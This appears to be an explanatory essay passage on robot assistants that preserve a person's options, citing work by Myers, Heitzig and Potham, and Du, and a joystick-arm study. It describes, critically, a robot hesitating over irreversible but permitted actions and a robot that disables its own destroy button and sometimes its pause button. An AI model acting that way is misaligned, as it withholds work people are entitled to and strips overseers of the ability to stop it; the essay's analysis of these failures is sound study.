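Most things worth doing rule out other options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has fewer choices of holiday destination after deciding to have a child. Nobody would want an assistant that discouraged them from having a child for that reason. A robot that guards the woman's options might also be slow to seal her letter, because a sealed letter can't be changed, or might keep holding her last strawberry in the air, like the lander that never lands.

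Defenders of the approach can reply that an option a person can never take isn't an option. Heitzig and Potham's robot eventually obeys because she could never attain a goal that it always postponed. It may ask her to confirm first. In one of their examples, where an order has a 10% chance of being mistaken, the best policy is to ask once. That is reasonable before posting a letter, but it would be tiresome before every small action in a repetitive task.

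Du and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of help. The robot could protect her options while it is unsure what she wants, then help her pursue her goal once she has stated it. She still needs a way to change her mind after committing, and a designer can provide one without making the robot hesitate.

*Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020) tested this with simulated users of a robot arm whose software learns to turn a few joystick signals into full arm movements. The users headed for the wrong coffee cup, then tried to switch to the right one. With ordinary training, those who tried to switch late could not, because no joystick movement led to the other cup any more. When the training also rewarded the software for keeping some input that led towards each goal, they could switch, and the arm still helped them towards the cup they seemed to want. However, the method only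 protects goals on the robot's list, so the letter would have to be on it.

She may also decide to do without the robot, temporarily or permanently. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that controls its own pause and destroy buttons. It usually disables the destroy button, since losing the robot would permanently reduce her power. It usually leaves the pause button working, but disables it if she is likely to use it too often or if the robot's help adds too much to her power. The person who depends most on the robot is therefore the most likely to be unable to pause it. A designer who uses such a formula should keep both buttons out of the robot's control.

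The formula also gives the robot no particular reason to make her less dependent on it. Heitzig and Potham suggest having the robot plan as though there were a small chance it would start acting at random. A robot that planned this way would score higher for leaving the kettle where she can reach it herself.
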